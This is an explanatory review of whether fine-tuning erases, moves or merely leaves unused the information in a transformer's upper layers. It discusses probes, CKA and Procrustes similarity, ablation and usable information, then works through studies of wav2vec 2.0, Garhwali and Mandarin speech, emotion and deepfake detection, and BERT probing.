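# Fine-tuning and layerwise specialisation: what is erased, and whether the training objective or the architecture put it there

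## Layers, training objectives and ways to measure what a layer holds

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large body of general data and trains it further for a narrower job, such as sorting questions by topic or transcribing speech. The network is a stack of layers, each of which turns the output of the one below it into a new set of numbers. Before fine-tuning, the layer whose output works best for a new task is often somewhere in the middle of the stack, and the last few layers do worse. After fine-tuning, the best layer is usually the top one. Researchers want to know whether fine-tuning erased what the last layers used to be good for, moved it to another layer, or left it in place but unused. They also want to know whether those layers were special to begin with because of the training objective (the loss and prediction targets of the original training) or the architecture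 (the fixed design of the network). They answer both questions with layer profiles, which plot some measured quantity against depth, and the answers depend a good deal on which quantity they plot.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are word pieces in a text model, short slices of sound in a speech model and square patches in an image model. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, a 12-layer text model from Google). A layer, also called a block, has two parts. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the content. The feedforward part processes each token separately, applying a linear map, a non-linear function and another linear map. Attention is therefore the only part of a layer that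 moves information between tokens.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there. Leaving out the normalisation steps, a layer does this to a vector h:

u = h + attention(h)

new h = u + feedforward(u)

The running total is called the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 adds is still in the total at layer 10, unless a layer in between adds a term that cancels it or is so large that layer 3's contribution becomes negligible by comparison.

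The head is a small output module on top of the last layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a language model's head as a single linear map from the final vector to a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training reduces the loss, a number that depends on the head's output. The loss therefore influences the top layer first and the lower layers only through the top one.

The phrase "layer 8" is ambiguous, because each block has several places to take a reading. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such places per block in 15 image models, on 18 datasets, and in a set of language models. In the image models, the best place overall was the output of the non-linear function inside the feedforward part in 64.8% of 270 model-dataset pairs, and the residual stream, the usual choice, in 5.9%. In the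 language models, a fixed reading 60% of the way up recovered on average 86% of the gain from searching every layer and place. In the image models, the best reading came from the final layer more often than from any other, though the best depth moved down as the test images grew less like the familiar ones. The pattern behind the opening puzzle is thus strong in text and weaker in vision.

### What training presses on, and what fine-tuning changes

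Pre-training, the general training that comes first, can use several objectives. In masked prediction, used to train BERT, the network receives "the cat ___ on the mat" and learns to recover "sat". In autoregressive training, used for GPT-2, it receives "the cat sat on the" and learns to predict "mat" from the left-hand context alone. A contrastive objective trains the network to tell a true match from distractors. SimCSE passes the same sentence through the network twice with different random noise and trains it to make the two resulting vectors similar to each other and different from those of other sentences. Supervised pre-training pairs a photograph with a human label such as "lion". The speech model wav2vec 2.0 combines masking with a contrastive objective, hiding stretches of audio and learning to pick out the true content from distractors. The representations in its late layers become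 more similar again to the audio features it started from.

Training objectives often come with particular architectures. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so each token can draw on the whole sentence, while GPT-2's attention excludes later tokens because the model is trained to predict them. If the two models have different layer profiles, comparing them is not enough to determine whether the objective or the attention direction is responsible.

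The training objective may still explain layerwise specialisation, the fact that different layers make different kinds of information easiest to read. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, pointed out that a classifier's loss directly trains the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and that any such separability in lower layers is a by-product. They trained linear classifiers on successive layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error fell at almost every step, from 94% at the first layer they tested to 31% at the last. These linear classifiers had the same task as the network itself. Masked prediction instead trains the last layer to separate hidden words, and nothing in that objective favours topics or speakers, so specialisation looks like a natural result of the loss. But this argument is about the top layers,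 and it does little to explain why one middle layer should do better than another.

Fine-tuning changes four things. Take BERT and a dataset called TREC-50, in which each question belongs to one of 50 types. The usual procedure removes the word-predicting head and attaches a new one with 50 outputs and random weights. The loss now scores question types instead of hidden words. The data are questions and no longer general text. And gradient descent, starting from the pre-trained values, adjusts the weights of every layer. The number of layers, their width, the direction of attention and the way the parts connect all stay as they were. (Strictly, the head is a piece of the architecture as well, so a run that swaps it alters the design at its very top.)

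Fine-tuning can have a large effect on the last layer. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, compared five sizes of BERT before and after fine-tuning. In the smallest, which has two layers, a small classifier trained on the last layer's output got 68.12% of question types right before fine-tuning and 84.04% after. They also counted the clusters needed to cover the data when no cluster may mix labels or overlap another. Fine-tuning reduced the count from 399 to 51, one more than the number of labels.

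Such a change shows that the architecture alone does not determine the layer profile, because the architecture below the head stayed the same. It does not show that the objective determines the profile, because the loss, the data and the head all changed at once. Experiments can separate these factors. For example, in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) fine-tuned 15 models only on objectives that use the pre-trained head or no head at all, so that no randomly initialised weights could send disruptive gradients down the stack.

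### Probes, similarity measures and ablation

A probe answers the question of what one can read from a layer. The researcher freezes the network, collects the output h of layer k for many inputs, and trains a small classifier on it, typically

prediction = softmax(W h + b)

where W and b belong to the probe alone and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so there are no bad local solutions to get stuck in, and differences between layers are not accidents of the fit. A good score still needs a baseline. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they found that probes on layers with purely random, untrained weights already brought the error down from 8% to 2%. Some of what a probe reads comes free with the architecture.

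Similarity measures quantify how far a layer's output has changed. To apply one to fine-tuning, the researcher runs the same n inputs through the model before and after. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per dimension, and the researcher subtracts the mean of each column. Networks can hold the same content in rotated coordinates. A good measure should ignore that rotation, so subtracting one matrix from the other is generally unsuitable.

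Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in X and a direction in Y whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The result stays the same under any invertible linear remapping of X or Y, including stretching. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any measure with this property gives the same score to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Billa used 290 inputs, and BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so plain CCA would have given a perfect score to almost any two layers. Kornblith and colleagues added that stretching affects training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the largest variance.

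Their replacement was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotation and overall scale only. It compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in X with the pattern in Y. Write ‖·‖ for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and s₁, s₂, … for the singular values of XᵀY, which give the strength of each direction the two matrices share. Then

linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

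and a value of 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. Procrustes distance rotates (or reflects) Y to lie as close to X as it can and measures what remains:

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

When both matrices are scaled to norm 1, the Procrustes distance d ranges from 0 to √2. The main difference between the two formulas, which *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains, is that CKA squares the shared strengths before adding them, while Procrustes distance adds them unsquared. Squaring makes the strongest directions account for nearly all of the CKA score.

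Neither a probe nor a similarity score says whether the network uses what a layer holds. For that, one has to interfere. The commonest intervention is ablation: choose a direction w of length 1, delete it from the layer's output while the network runs,

h′ = h − (h·w)w

and see how much the final answers suffer, compared with deleting a random direction.

### What "most information" can mean

It is common to say that after fine-tuning the final layer carries most of the task information. If that means the final layer holds more about the label than the layers under it, it is false. In a plain stack each layer computes its output from the output of the layer below and from nothing else. The label Y, the input X and the layers H₁, H₂ and so on therefore form a chain, and for any such chain the data processing inequality gives

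I(Y; H₂) ≤ I(Y; H₁)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable provides about another. Residual connections do not get round this, since the residual stream is itself the output of the layer. Fine-tuning does not get round it either. Alain and Bengio saw the apparent contradiction with their own results, in which deeper layers did better, and concluded that networks are in the business of making representations convenient for computation.

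*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only language models, the GPT type, two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last token. The weights that allow such a collision form a set of measure zero, and gradient descent from a random start lands in that set with probability zero. Billions of comparisons on six models turned up no collision, and the paper's algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the vectors of a single layer. Since fine-tuning consists of further gradient steps, the result should still hold afterwards. Coarse rounding of the numbers can break the guarantee, and the proof covers only text, where the possible inputs are a finite set, and not sound or images. For these language models, "fine-tuning erased it" must therefore mean that a particular method of reading the vectors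 can no longer recover the information about the prompt, even though it is still there.

The claim about the final layer can be literally true of a single token. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". A vector for the word alone cannot distinguish these roles, but it can once attention has added information from the neighbouring words. The extreme case is the special marker that BERT puts in front of every sentence and that classifiers often read. Its starting vector is the same for every input, so it initially holds no information about the sentence, and all the information it holds at the top layer came in through attention. Averages over tokens, which are also popular, can gain information in the same way. The average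 word vector is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" until attention has mixed in the word order. In all these cases, the information was already elsewhere in the lower layer, and attention moved it.

The other true reading concerns accessibility, as a toy case shows. Let a and b be fair coin flips with values 0 or 1, and let the label be a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose layer 1 holds a and b, and layer 2 holds a, b and their product ab. (One feedforward unit can compute the product by outputting a + b − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise.) Both layers determine the label completely, so both hold one bit about it. On layer 1, the best-fitting linear probe sets its weights to zero and gives every case a probability of one half, which is 50% accuracy. A hand-picked threshold could get three of the four cases right, but no linear rule gets all four.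 On layer 2, the label equals a + b − 2ab, which is linear in the values the layer holds, so the probe scores 100%. A third layer could then keep only the label, discarding a and b.

| Layer and contents | Bits about the label | Linear probe for the label | Bits about a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a, b | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2: a, b, ab | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 3: a XOR b | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The probe's score doubles from layer 1 to layer 2, although both layers hold the same information. Layer 3 gets the same score as layer 2 but no longer holds *a*. Probe scores across layers for the new task's label are therefore no evidence of whether the old content survives, and testing that requires probing for the old content.

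Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned accessibility into a quantity. Fix a family V of allowed predictors, linear probes for instance. The usable information from H to Y is

I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | H)

where H_V(Y | H) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when given H, and H_V(Y) is the same without H. In the coin example, with V linear, layer 1 has zero usable bits and layer 2 has one. Computation can increase this quantity. Their illustration is an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does and is useless to a reader without the means to decrypt it. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it more carefully, I think rightly expressed as a point about two different quantities: processing makes existing information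 more usable and creates none.

The usual view was that probes should be simple, because a powerful one might learn the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues argued the reverse. If a probe is an estimate of mutual information, the best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate, and learning the task is no different from finding it in the representation. But with an unlimited probe, no layer could ever beat the layer below, and the rising and humped profiles that started this discussion would vanish. Pimentel and colleagues accepted something close to this. BERT's vectors, taken together, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, and they concluded that the field needed a proper definition of ease of extraction. Usable information is such a definition, but it makes any statement about where information is depend on the probe used to extract it.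 *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that similarity has the same dependence, so two layers can appear different with a rigid probe and identical with a more flexible one.

### Where probes and CKA mislead

A probe may score highly even when the network contributes little. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a control that encoded only the identity of each word, and found that BERT carried measurably more information about parts of speech in just five of eleven languages.

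A more serious problem is that a network may not use the information a probe can read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into many features and ranks them twice, once by their weight in a probe and once by how strongly the model's output responds to them. Ablating features that rank high on both lists flips the output far more often than ablating the same number of random features or features that matter only to the probe. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that solves Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many puzzle variables from its internal states, but deleting the probes' directions did about as little harm as deleting random ones.

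It is tempting to conclude that the network ignores those variables, but Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why that does not follow. Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as the pair (y, y). A probe may rely on the first copy while the network relies on the second. Deleting the probe's direction then costs the network nothing, although y is exactly what the network needs. Jiang tested for this by training a fresh probe after each deletion, and in every case the new probe recovered the old accuracy. So Jiang deleted directions repeatedly, until no linear probe beat chance or a budget ran out. On two tasks that involve tracking a running state, deleting a single direction had cost at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the whole set cost between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, against less than 4% for random sets of the same size.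 The networks had been using the readable information all along. (Many runs hit the budget before the probe fell to chance, and a non-linear trace could survive in any of them.)

The layer where a variable is easiest to read can differ from the layer where the network is most fragile. Jiang probed Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets nest. The probe scored highest at layer 11, with 98.8%, but deleting a single direction did the most damage at layer 7, about 30 points on average, with a wide spread between runs. The two layers also differed in the other pretrained models on that task.

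CKA has weaknesses too, mainly that it can miss the loss of low-variance directions, because the squared terms in its formula give them little weight. Suppose a layer has 90% of its variance in one direction and 1% in each of ten others, and the ten are deleted. CKA between the original and the remainder is 0.999, which would normally be reported as no change. Procrustes distance, on its scale from 0 to 1.41, is 0.32. If the ten deleted directions held the speaker's identity, CKA would barely reflect its loss. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) found a similar problem in BERT's last layer. The study removed directions of variance from the smallest upwards until each measure showed more difference than there is between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. CKA reached that point only after 97% of the directions were removed,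 when the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had already fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, when the probe was at 70%. A weighted version of CCA reached it earliest, at about 55%, but it was so sensitive to the random seed that it showed a greater distance between the same layer in two BERTs than between any two layers compared within one. This sensitivity should matter less for fine-tuning, where a model is compared with an earlier version of itself.

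CKA can also understate similarity. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that moving a subset of the points, even a single outlier, far enough along one direction can sharply lower CKA, even when the same linear boundary still separates the classes with the same margin. This matters for fine-tuning because Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning pushes the clusters of different labels apart while largely keeping their relative positions. A steep fall in CKA at the top layer may therefore mostly reflect classes moving apart, and the older content may still be decodable.

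CKA can also show similarity that is not real when there are many dimensions and few inputs, as *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists corrected versions. Billa's 290 inputs are few enough to risk this bias, which is one reason the Procrustes distances reported beside the CKA values are useful. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), finds that Procrustes distance generally follows changes in a model's behaviour better than CKA does, though no measure did best on every test.

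## How fine-tuning changes the layers of a speech model

Speech recognition is the clearest case because the new task has so little in common with the original one. A model that learned to identify missing stretches of sound now has to write down letters. The best-known study of this change, *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), trained a model on up to 53,200 hours of audio without transcripts. After fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings), and with the help of a separate language model, it reached a word error rate of 4.8% on clean English recordings. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

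### wav2vec 2.0 before fine-tuning

The lowest part of wav2vec 2.0 is a convolutional network, which turns the sound wave into one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of audio. These vectors, called frames, go into a transformer with 12 layers in the Base version and 24 in the Large one. Pre-training hides about 49% of the frames by replacing each with the same placeholder vector. A separate module converts each original frame into a code by choosing one of 320 entries from each of two tables. For every hidden frame, the network has to pick the true code from 101 candidates. The other 100 are the codes of other hidden frames in the same recording.

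Write c for the top layer's output at a hidden frame, q for the true code, and sim for the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Then

loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q) / 0.1) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′) / 0.1) ]

where the sum runs over all 101 candidates q′. (A smaller second term encourages the model to use all the codes equally often.) The loss falls as c moves closer to q, and q is a coarse copy of the frame that would have entered the transformer at that moment. Pre-training therefore pushes the top of the transformer to resemble the bottom.

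In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) measured how the intermediate layers behave in the Base model, a Large model trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, another Large model trained on 60,000 hours, and fine-tuned versions. They compared layers using a form of CCA that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the representation. With 150,000 frames and at most 1,024 dimensions, they had enough inputs for CCA to be informative.

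For phones (individual speech sounds, 39 in their labelling) and words, they used mutual information. They averaged the frames in the middle third of each phone or across each whole word, clustered the averages, and measured how much information the clusters preserved about the labels. Clustering keeps only the coarse differences between vectors, so this measure reflects how prominent a label is in them and can rise with depth. Attention can also raise or lower it by moving information between frames. For word meaning, they computed CCA between the speech vectors and GloVe vectors, which come from text alone.

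The transformer's layers grew less similar to the convolutional network's output up to the middle layers, then more similar again. Pasad and colleagues called this autoencoder-style behaviour, after networks that learn to reproduce their own input, and noted that other researchers had found something similar in BERT. Linguistic information was easiest to find in the middle layers, which least resembled the input.

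| Information | Best layers, Base (12) | Best layers, Large (24), 60,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 6–7 | 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | much as for phones | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 7–8 | 14–16 |

The Large model has two peaks for phones because phone information dips at about layers 13 to 17, where word information is high. The Large model trained on only 960 hours has no such dip. Pasad and colleagues attributed the difference to the amount of training data, which would mean that data can change a layer profile even when the objective and the architecture stay the same. But according to Baevski and colleagues, the two Large models also differ in the number of training steps (250,000 against 600,000), in how the convolutional part normalises its signal, and in whether training skips layers at random, so the amount of data may not be the only cause.

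### Learning to write letters

Fine-tuning for speech recognition adds a randomly initialised linear head to the last layer. The head has about 30 outputs, mostly letters, plus a marker for the boundary between words. A transcript gives the letters but not when they occur. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a loss that does not require those times. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains it plainly.

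For every frame, the head outputs a probability for each character and for an extra "blank" symbol. To turn a string of frame labels into text, one merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. Writing "–" for a blank, the six labels c c – a a t give "cat", and so do c – a – – t. (A blank between the two l's is what stops "hello" from collapsing into "helo".) The probability of a transcript Y, given audio X with T frames, is a sum over every label string A that collapses to Y:

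p(Y | X) = Σ p₁(a₁ | X) · p₂(a₂ | X) · … · p_T(a_T | X)

The loss is −log p(Y | X). There are 84 ways to spell "cat" in six frames and about 10⁴⁰ ways to fit 50 letters into 100 frames, so the computation merges partial strings that have reached the same point instead of listing every complete string.

The product matters for the layer profile because it treats each frame's label as independent of the other labels given the audio, so the head cannot use one letter to help choose the next. Any context needed for that choice must already be in the frame's top-layer vector, in a form that a linear map can read.

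Baevski and colleagues trained only the head for the first 10,000 updates, then trained the transformer as well. They kept the convolutional network frozen throughout, so the features at the bottom of the transformer are identical before and after fine-tuning, which makes the comparison that follows easier.

Pasad and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the upper layers no longer returned towards the input but moved away from the convolutional features. These layers also changed the most from their state before fine-tuning, which led the researchers to suspect that they were a poor starting point for the new task. Consistent with this, resetting a few of them before fine-tuning reduced errors.

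The information in the upper layers changed less uniformly. In the Large model, word information rose in every layer from 19 to 24, but phone information did not always rise, and the measures of word meaning showed no comparable improvement. This makes sense because the model was learning to spell, and English spelling tracks words more closely than it tracks sounds. Transcription also does not require much understanding. Pasad and colleagues ran 11 tests of whether distances between word vectors agree with human judgements of similarity, and the best layer for these was layer 15 both before and after fine-tuning. So even within a single model, the claim that the best layer moves to the top applies only to the information that the new task trains.

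### The last two layers

When Pasad and colleagues fed complete recordings to the pre-trained models, at least one of the last two layers usually departed from the trend of the layers below it. The irregularity disappeared when they hid parts of the input, as in pre-training, and examined only the hidden segments. Phone and word information also improved in the last two layers, but declined in all the others.

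A likely reason is that the contrastive loss scores only masked frames. Pre-training therefore does not directly constrain the last layer's output for visible frames, which are what a probe normally gets. Some of the apparent weakness of the top layers may come from testing them on frames that the loss did not score. CTC uses the output at every frame, and the fine-tuned models do not show the irregularity. Pasad and colleagues also connected the irregularity to the training objective, though they left the exact relationship open.

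### The same shift in Garhwali

Batra, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeds Before Objectives*, found a similar shift in a newer model and a very different language. The model, w2v-BERT 2.0, has 24 layers and 580 million parameters, and its pre-training combines a contrastive objective with masked prediction. They fine-tuned it with CTC on 8.8 hours of Garhwali, a Himalayan language with about 2.5 million speakers. They then built layer profiles of the original and fine-tuned models by training separate linear CTC probes on each, at a range of layers from 4 to 24.

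Before fine-tuning, the best probe was at layer 16, with a word error rate of 85.8%, and the probe at layer 24 had an error rate of 99.5%. After fine-tuning, the error fell steadily with depth, and the best probe was at layer 24, with 46.6%. Fine-tuning reduced the error by 9 percentage points at layer 4, 48 at layer 20 and 53 at layer 24.

These probing results come from one random seed. Batra and colleagues call them exploratory, because their main argument is that single-seed results are unreliable when training data are this scarce. Still, the complete model's error rate varied only between 46.3% and 47.9% over five seeds, so a change of 53 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The exact location of the earlier peak is less certain.

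Word error is also an insensitive measure near 100%. A probe that gets each letter right 70% of the time, independently, gets 83% of five-letter words wrong, so layer 16 of the original model may have held a good deal of usable information about letters despite its high word error. Batra and colleagues describe the original profile as the familiar autoencoder one, but they measured only how well a probe could read each layer, not how closely the layer resembled the input. Their experiment supports the claim that the best layer moves to the top, but adds no evidence about the return towards the input that Pasad and colleagues reported.

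### How much of this is true by construction

A sceptic could object that the top layer comes out best because the training made sure of it. The model's head is a linear map on layer 24, trained with CTC. The probe is also a linear map on layer 24, trained with CTC. Let h stand for the layer's vectors after fine-tuning, W for the weights of any linear map, and W* for the weights of the model's own head. Then

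min over W of loss(W, h) ≤ loss(W*, h)

because the head is one of the maps that the probe is free to become. On the training data, a fully trained probe cannot have a higher loss than the head. On the Garhwali test data, the probe's 46.6% compares with 46.7% for the complete model from the same seed. The probe at layer 24 has essentially measured the model's own error rate a second time.

The objection is correct about the top layer, because good performance there on the new task after fine-tuning shows only that the fine-tuning worked. But the inequality does not apply to the layers below. Fine-tuning could have changed only layer 24, yet layer 20 improved by 48 points. It could also have made the letters readable by layer 12 and passed them unchanged through the residual stream to the layers above, which would have produced a plateau. Instead, the Garhwali model improves steadily from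 layer to layer.

Fine-tuning did not require the top layers to stop resembling the input. A head with about 30 outputs uses at most about 30 directions of the final vector, which has 1,024 dimensions in the Large wav2vec 2.0. Fine-tuning could have rearranged those few directions and left the rest alone. The similarity scores of Pasad and colleagues should then have stayed fairly high, unless the 30 directions had come to account for most of the variance. The pretraining loss rewarded the resemblance that was lost, but the CTC loss has no term that rewards or penalises it.

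A better test looks at information that the new loss does not involve, since no inequality fixes what happens to it. Wang, Yang and Yuan (2025) did this in *Normalization through Fine-tuning*. They took wav2vec 2.0 Large, trained on 960 hours of English, and fine-tuned three versions of it on recordings of 400 Mandarin speakers. One version classified the tone of a syllable (five classes), another classified its final (the part after the initial consonant, 39 classes), and the third classified the speaker's sex. At each layer they reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions and used a variant of CCA to measure how strongly the vectors correlated with each kind of label.

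In the original model, the correlation with the speaker's sex was higher in the lower and upper layers than in the middle, while the correlations with tones and finals were highest in the middle. This would be expected if the upper layers return to something like the raw sound. After fine-tuning, the correlation with the label the model was trained on rose from the middle layers to the last, while the correlations with the other labels fell over the same layers.

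The fading was not necessary. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on tone and sex together, by adding the two losses. It classified 95.4% of tones correctly, against 96.0% for the model trained on tone alone. In a two-dimensional map of the last layer, the tone-only model mixed male and female voices, while the joint model kept them apart. The same architecture can thus do the tone task about equally well with or without a visible trace of the speaker's sex at the top, and the choice of loss decided which. (The trace might survive in the tone-only model outside the 100 dimensions that the analysis kept.)

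### Tasks where the best layer does not move to the top

Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, found that the best single frozen layer was never one of the top two, on tasks from phone recognition to identifying what a speaker wants. Fine-tuning does not always fix this.

Emotion recognition is the clearest exception. In *VARAN*, Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of speech model, Data2Vec and WavLM, with three kinds of output. The first used a head on the last layer. The second used a head on a weighted sum of all layers, with the same learned weights for every recording. The third, their own method VARAN, used a separate head on every layer and learned how much weight to give each one for a given recording. The table shows their results when they trained the whole transformer, with emotion accuracy on the RAVDESS dataset and word error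 rates on the GigaSpeech speech recognition dataset.

| Model | Emotion accuracy: last layer / weighted sum / VARAN | Word error: last layer / weighted sum / VARAN |
|---|---|---|
| Data2Vec Base | 50% / 49% / 57% | 33.5% / 79.2% / 42.9% |
| Data2Vec Large | 39% / 73% / 79% | 27.7% / 63.3% / 27.5% |
| WavLM Base | 65% / 64% / 70% | 50.7% / 67.4% / 59.7% |
| WavLM Large | 46% / 73% / 75% | 31.6% / 26.7% / 26.3% |

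For speech recognition, the last layer is usually the best choice or close to it, except in WavLM Large. For emotion recognition, the last layer is far behind the best choice in the two Large models. VARAN also needs an initial guess about which layers will be useful, and the best guesses centred on the middle layers for RAVDESS and on the last layer for speech recognition. On a second emotion dataset, IEMOCAP, the differences were smaller and inconsistent in direction.

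These results come from separate training runs, not probes of one network, so they do not give a layer profile. They also reflect how easy each design is to train. A weighted sum could match the last-layer head by putting all its weight on the last layer, so its word error of 79% against 34% cannot be due to missing information. The 39% on emotion does not show a limit of the architecture either. The last layer of a 24-layer model could represent emotion, but fine-tuning did not make it do so. The argument from construction assumes that training succeeds, which it may not if the task is difficult or there is little data.

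Fine-tuning can also make a probe's accuracy more even across layers. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) examined three audio-language models, which take in sound as well as text. It reports that in the original models, a probe's accuracy at recognising emotion from the sound of the voice fell with depth, while its accuracy at recognising sentiment from the words rose. Fine-tuning improved the recognition of vocal emotion most in the layers where it had been worst and changed the early layers only modestly.

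Fine-tuning does not always change the top layers most. *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to transcribe speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking. At the earliest and latest layers, probes for detecting the disorder gave much the same results as before fine-tuning. The study attributes this to weak gradients in the earliest layers and to classes that were already well separated in the latest ones. A simpler explanation for the stability at the top may be that Whisper was trained to transcribe speech from the start, so its last layers were not specialised for an unrelated pre-training task.

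Pasad's thesis contains a related result for HuBERT, another 12-layer speech model. When Pasad fully fine-tuned HuBERT to classify either what speakers were doing in a conversation or the subject of a spoken command, the similarity between old and new representations dropped most steeply over layers 0 to 2 and layers 9 to 12. Pasad suggests that the lowest layers may be adapting to a different kind of recording. When Pasad instead used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, the similarity stayed above 0.9 up to layer 9 and then fell sharply in the last three layers. How far down the layers the change reaches therefore depends partly on the fine-tuning method.

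The evidence is hardest to interpret for detecting artificial speech. In frozen models, the useful layers are again mostly below the top. Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, cite earlier work in which layers 22 to 24 of a 24-layer model were the least informative. *The Affective Bridge* (2025), by Li, Lyv and colleagues, measures the effect of fine-tuning by training a detector on each layer and averaging the results. Fine-tuning a speech recognition encoder on a dataset's training part reduced the average equal error rate (the rate at which false alarms and misses are equally common) from 5.4% to 0.3% on one dataset, but raised it from 8.2% to 21.8% on another, FakeOrReal. Two of the other three encoders also got worse on FakeOrReal. These averages cannot show whether the top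 layers improved while the rest declined, but they do show that training on a task can make layers worse at it on average.

The head can also be attached to an earlier layer. *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) mentions work by Lee and colleagues, who fine-tuned XLS-R for deepfake detection using features from its fifth layer, with good results. If the loss depends only on the fifth layer, no gradient reaches the layers above it, and they keep their pre-trained weights. The argument from construction then applies to layer 5. The last layer usually performs best after fine-tuning partly because researchers usually attach the head there.

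## Whether specialisation is lost, moved or only unused

When Wang and colleagues trained a speech model to recognise Mandarin tones, information about the speaker's sex faded from its upper layers. "Erased" could describe several different outcomes here, and the most common evidence, a lower score on an old task, is compatible with all of them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether a model's knowledge is lost or only hidden.

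### Four meanings of "erased"

| Meaning | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | No layer gives access to the old information | Train new probes for it on every layer, and compare them with probes on the original model and on an untrained one |
| Moved | The information is readable, but only at other layers | Compare its layer profile before and after fine-tuning |
| Unused | The information is readable but no longer affects the output | Delete it while the network runs and see whether the answers change |
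| Suppressed | The ability has vanished from the output but returns easily | Prune a few neurons or retrain briefly, and compare with a model that never had the ability |

The meanings can overlap, since a suppressed ability may also be readable. Whether something counts as "lost" also depends on the probe, because a GPT-type model almost always preserves its entire prompt in some form. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) uses a similar scheme for continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another. It distinguishes retained, seemingly deleted, recovered, decodable and lost concepts.

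The data used to train the probe also matter. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) examines what happens to a model's knowledge of certain grammar rules when they are removed from the fine-tuning data. Its linear probe is trained only on sequences that follow the remaining rules, then tested on sequences that use a deleted rule. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rule in the same way as the others. A probe also trained on the deleted rules could succeed even if the model now represented them in a new format that its later layers could not use. The study reports the best score from any layer, which suits a test for loss but would hide a move between layers.

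### What probes still find in text encoders

Most of the older evidence comes from BERT and its relatives, which researchers studied intensively between 2020 and 2022. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which). They then froze each model and trained small neural networks as probes for eight kinds of linguistic information. For four of these, the table shows the original BERT's F1 score (which penalises both missed and false labels) and the change from that score for the other models.

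| Probe | Original BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrase types | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
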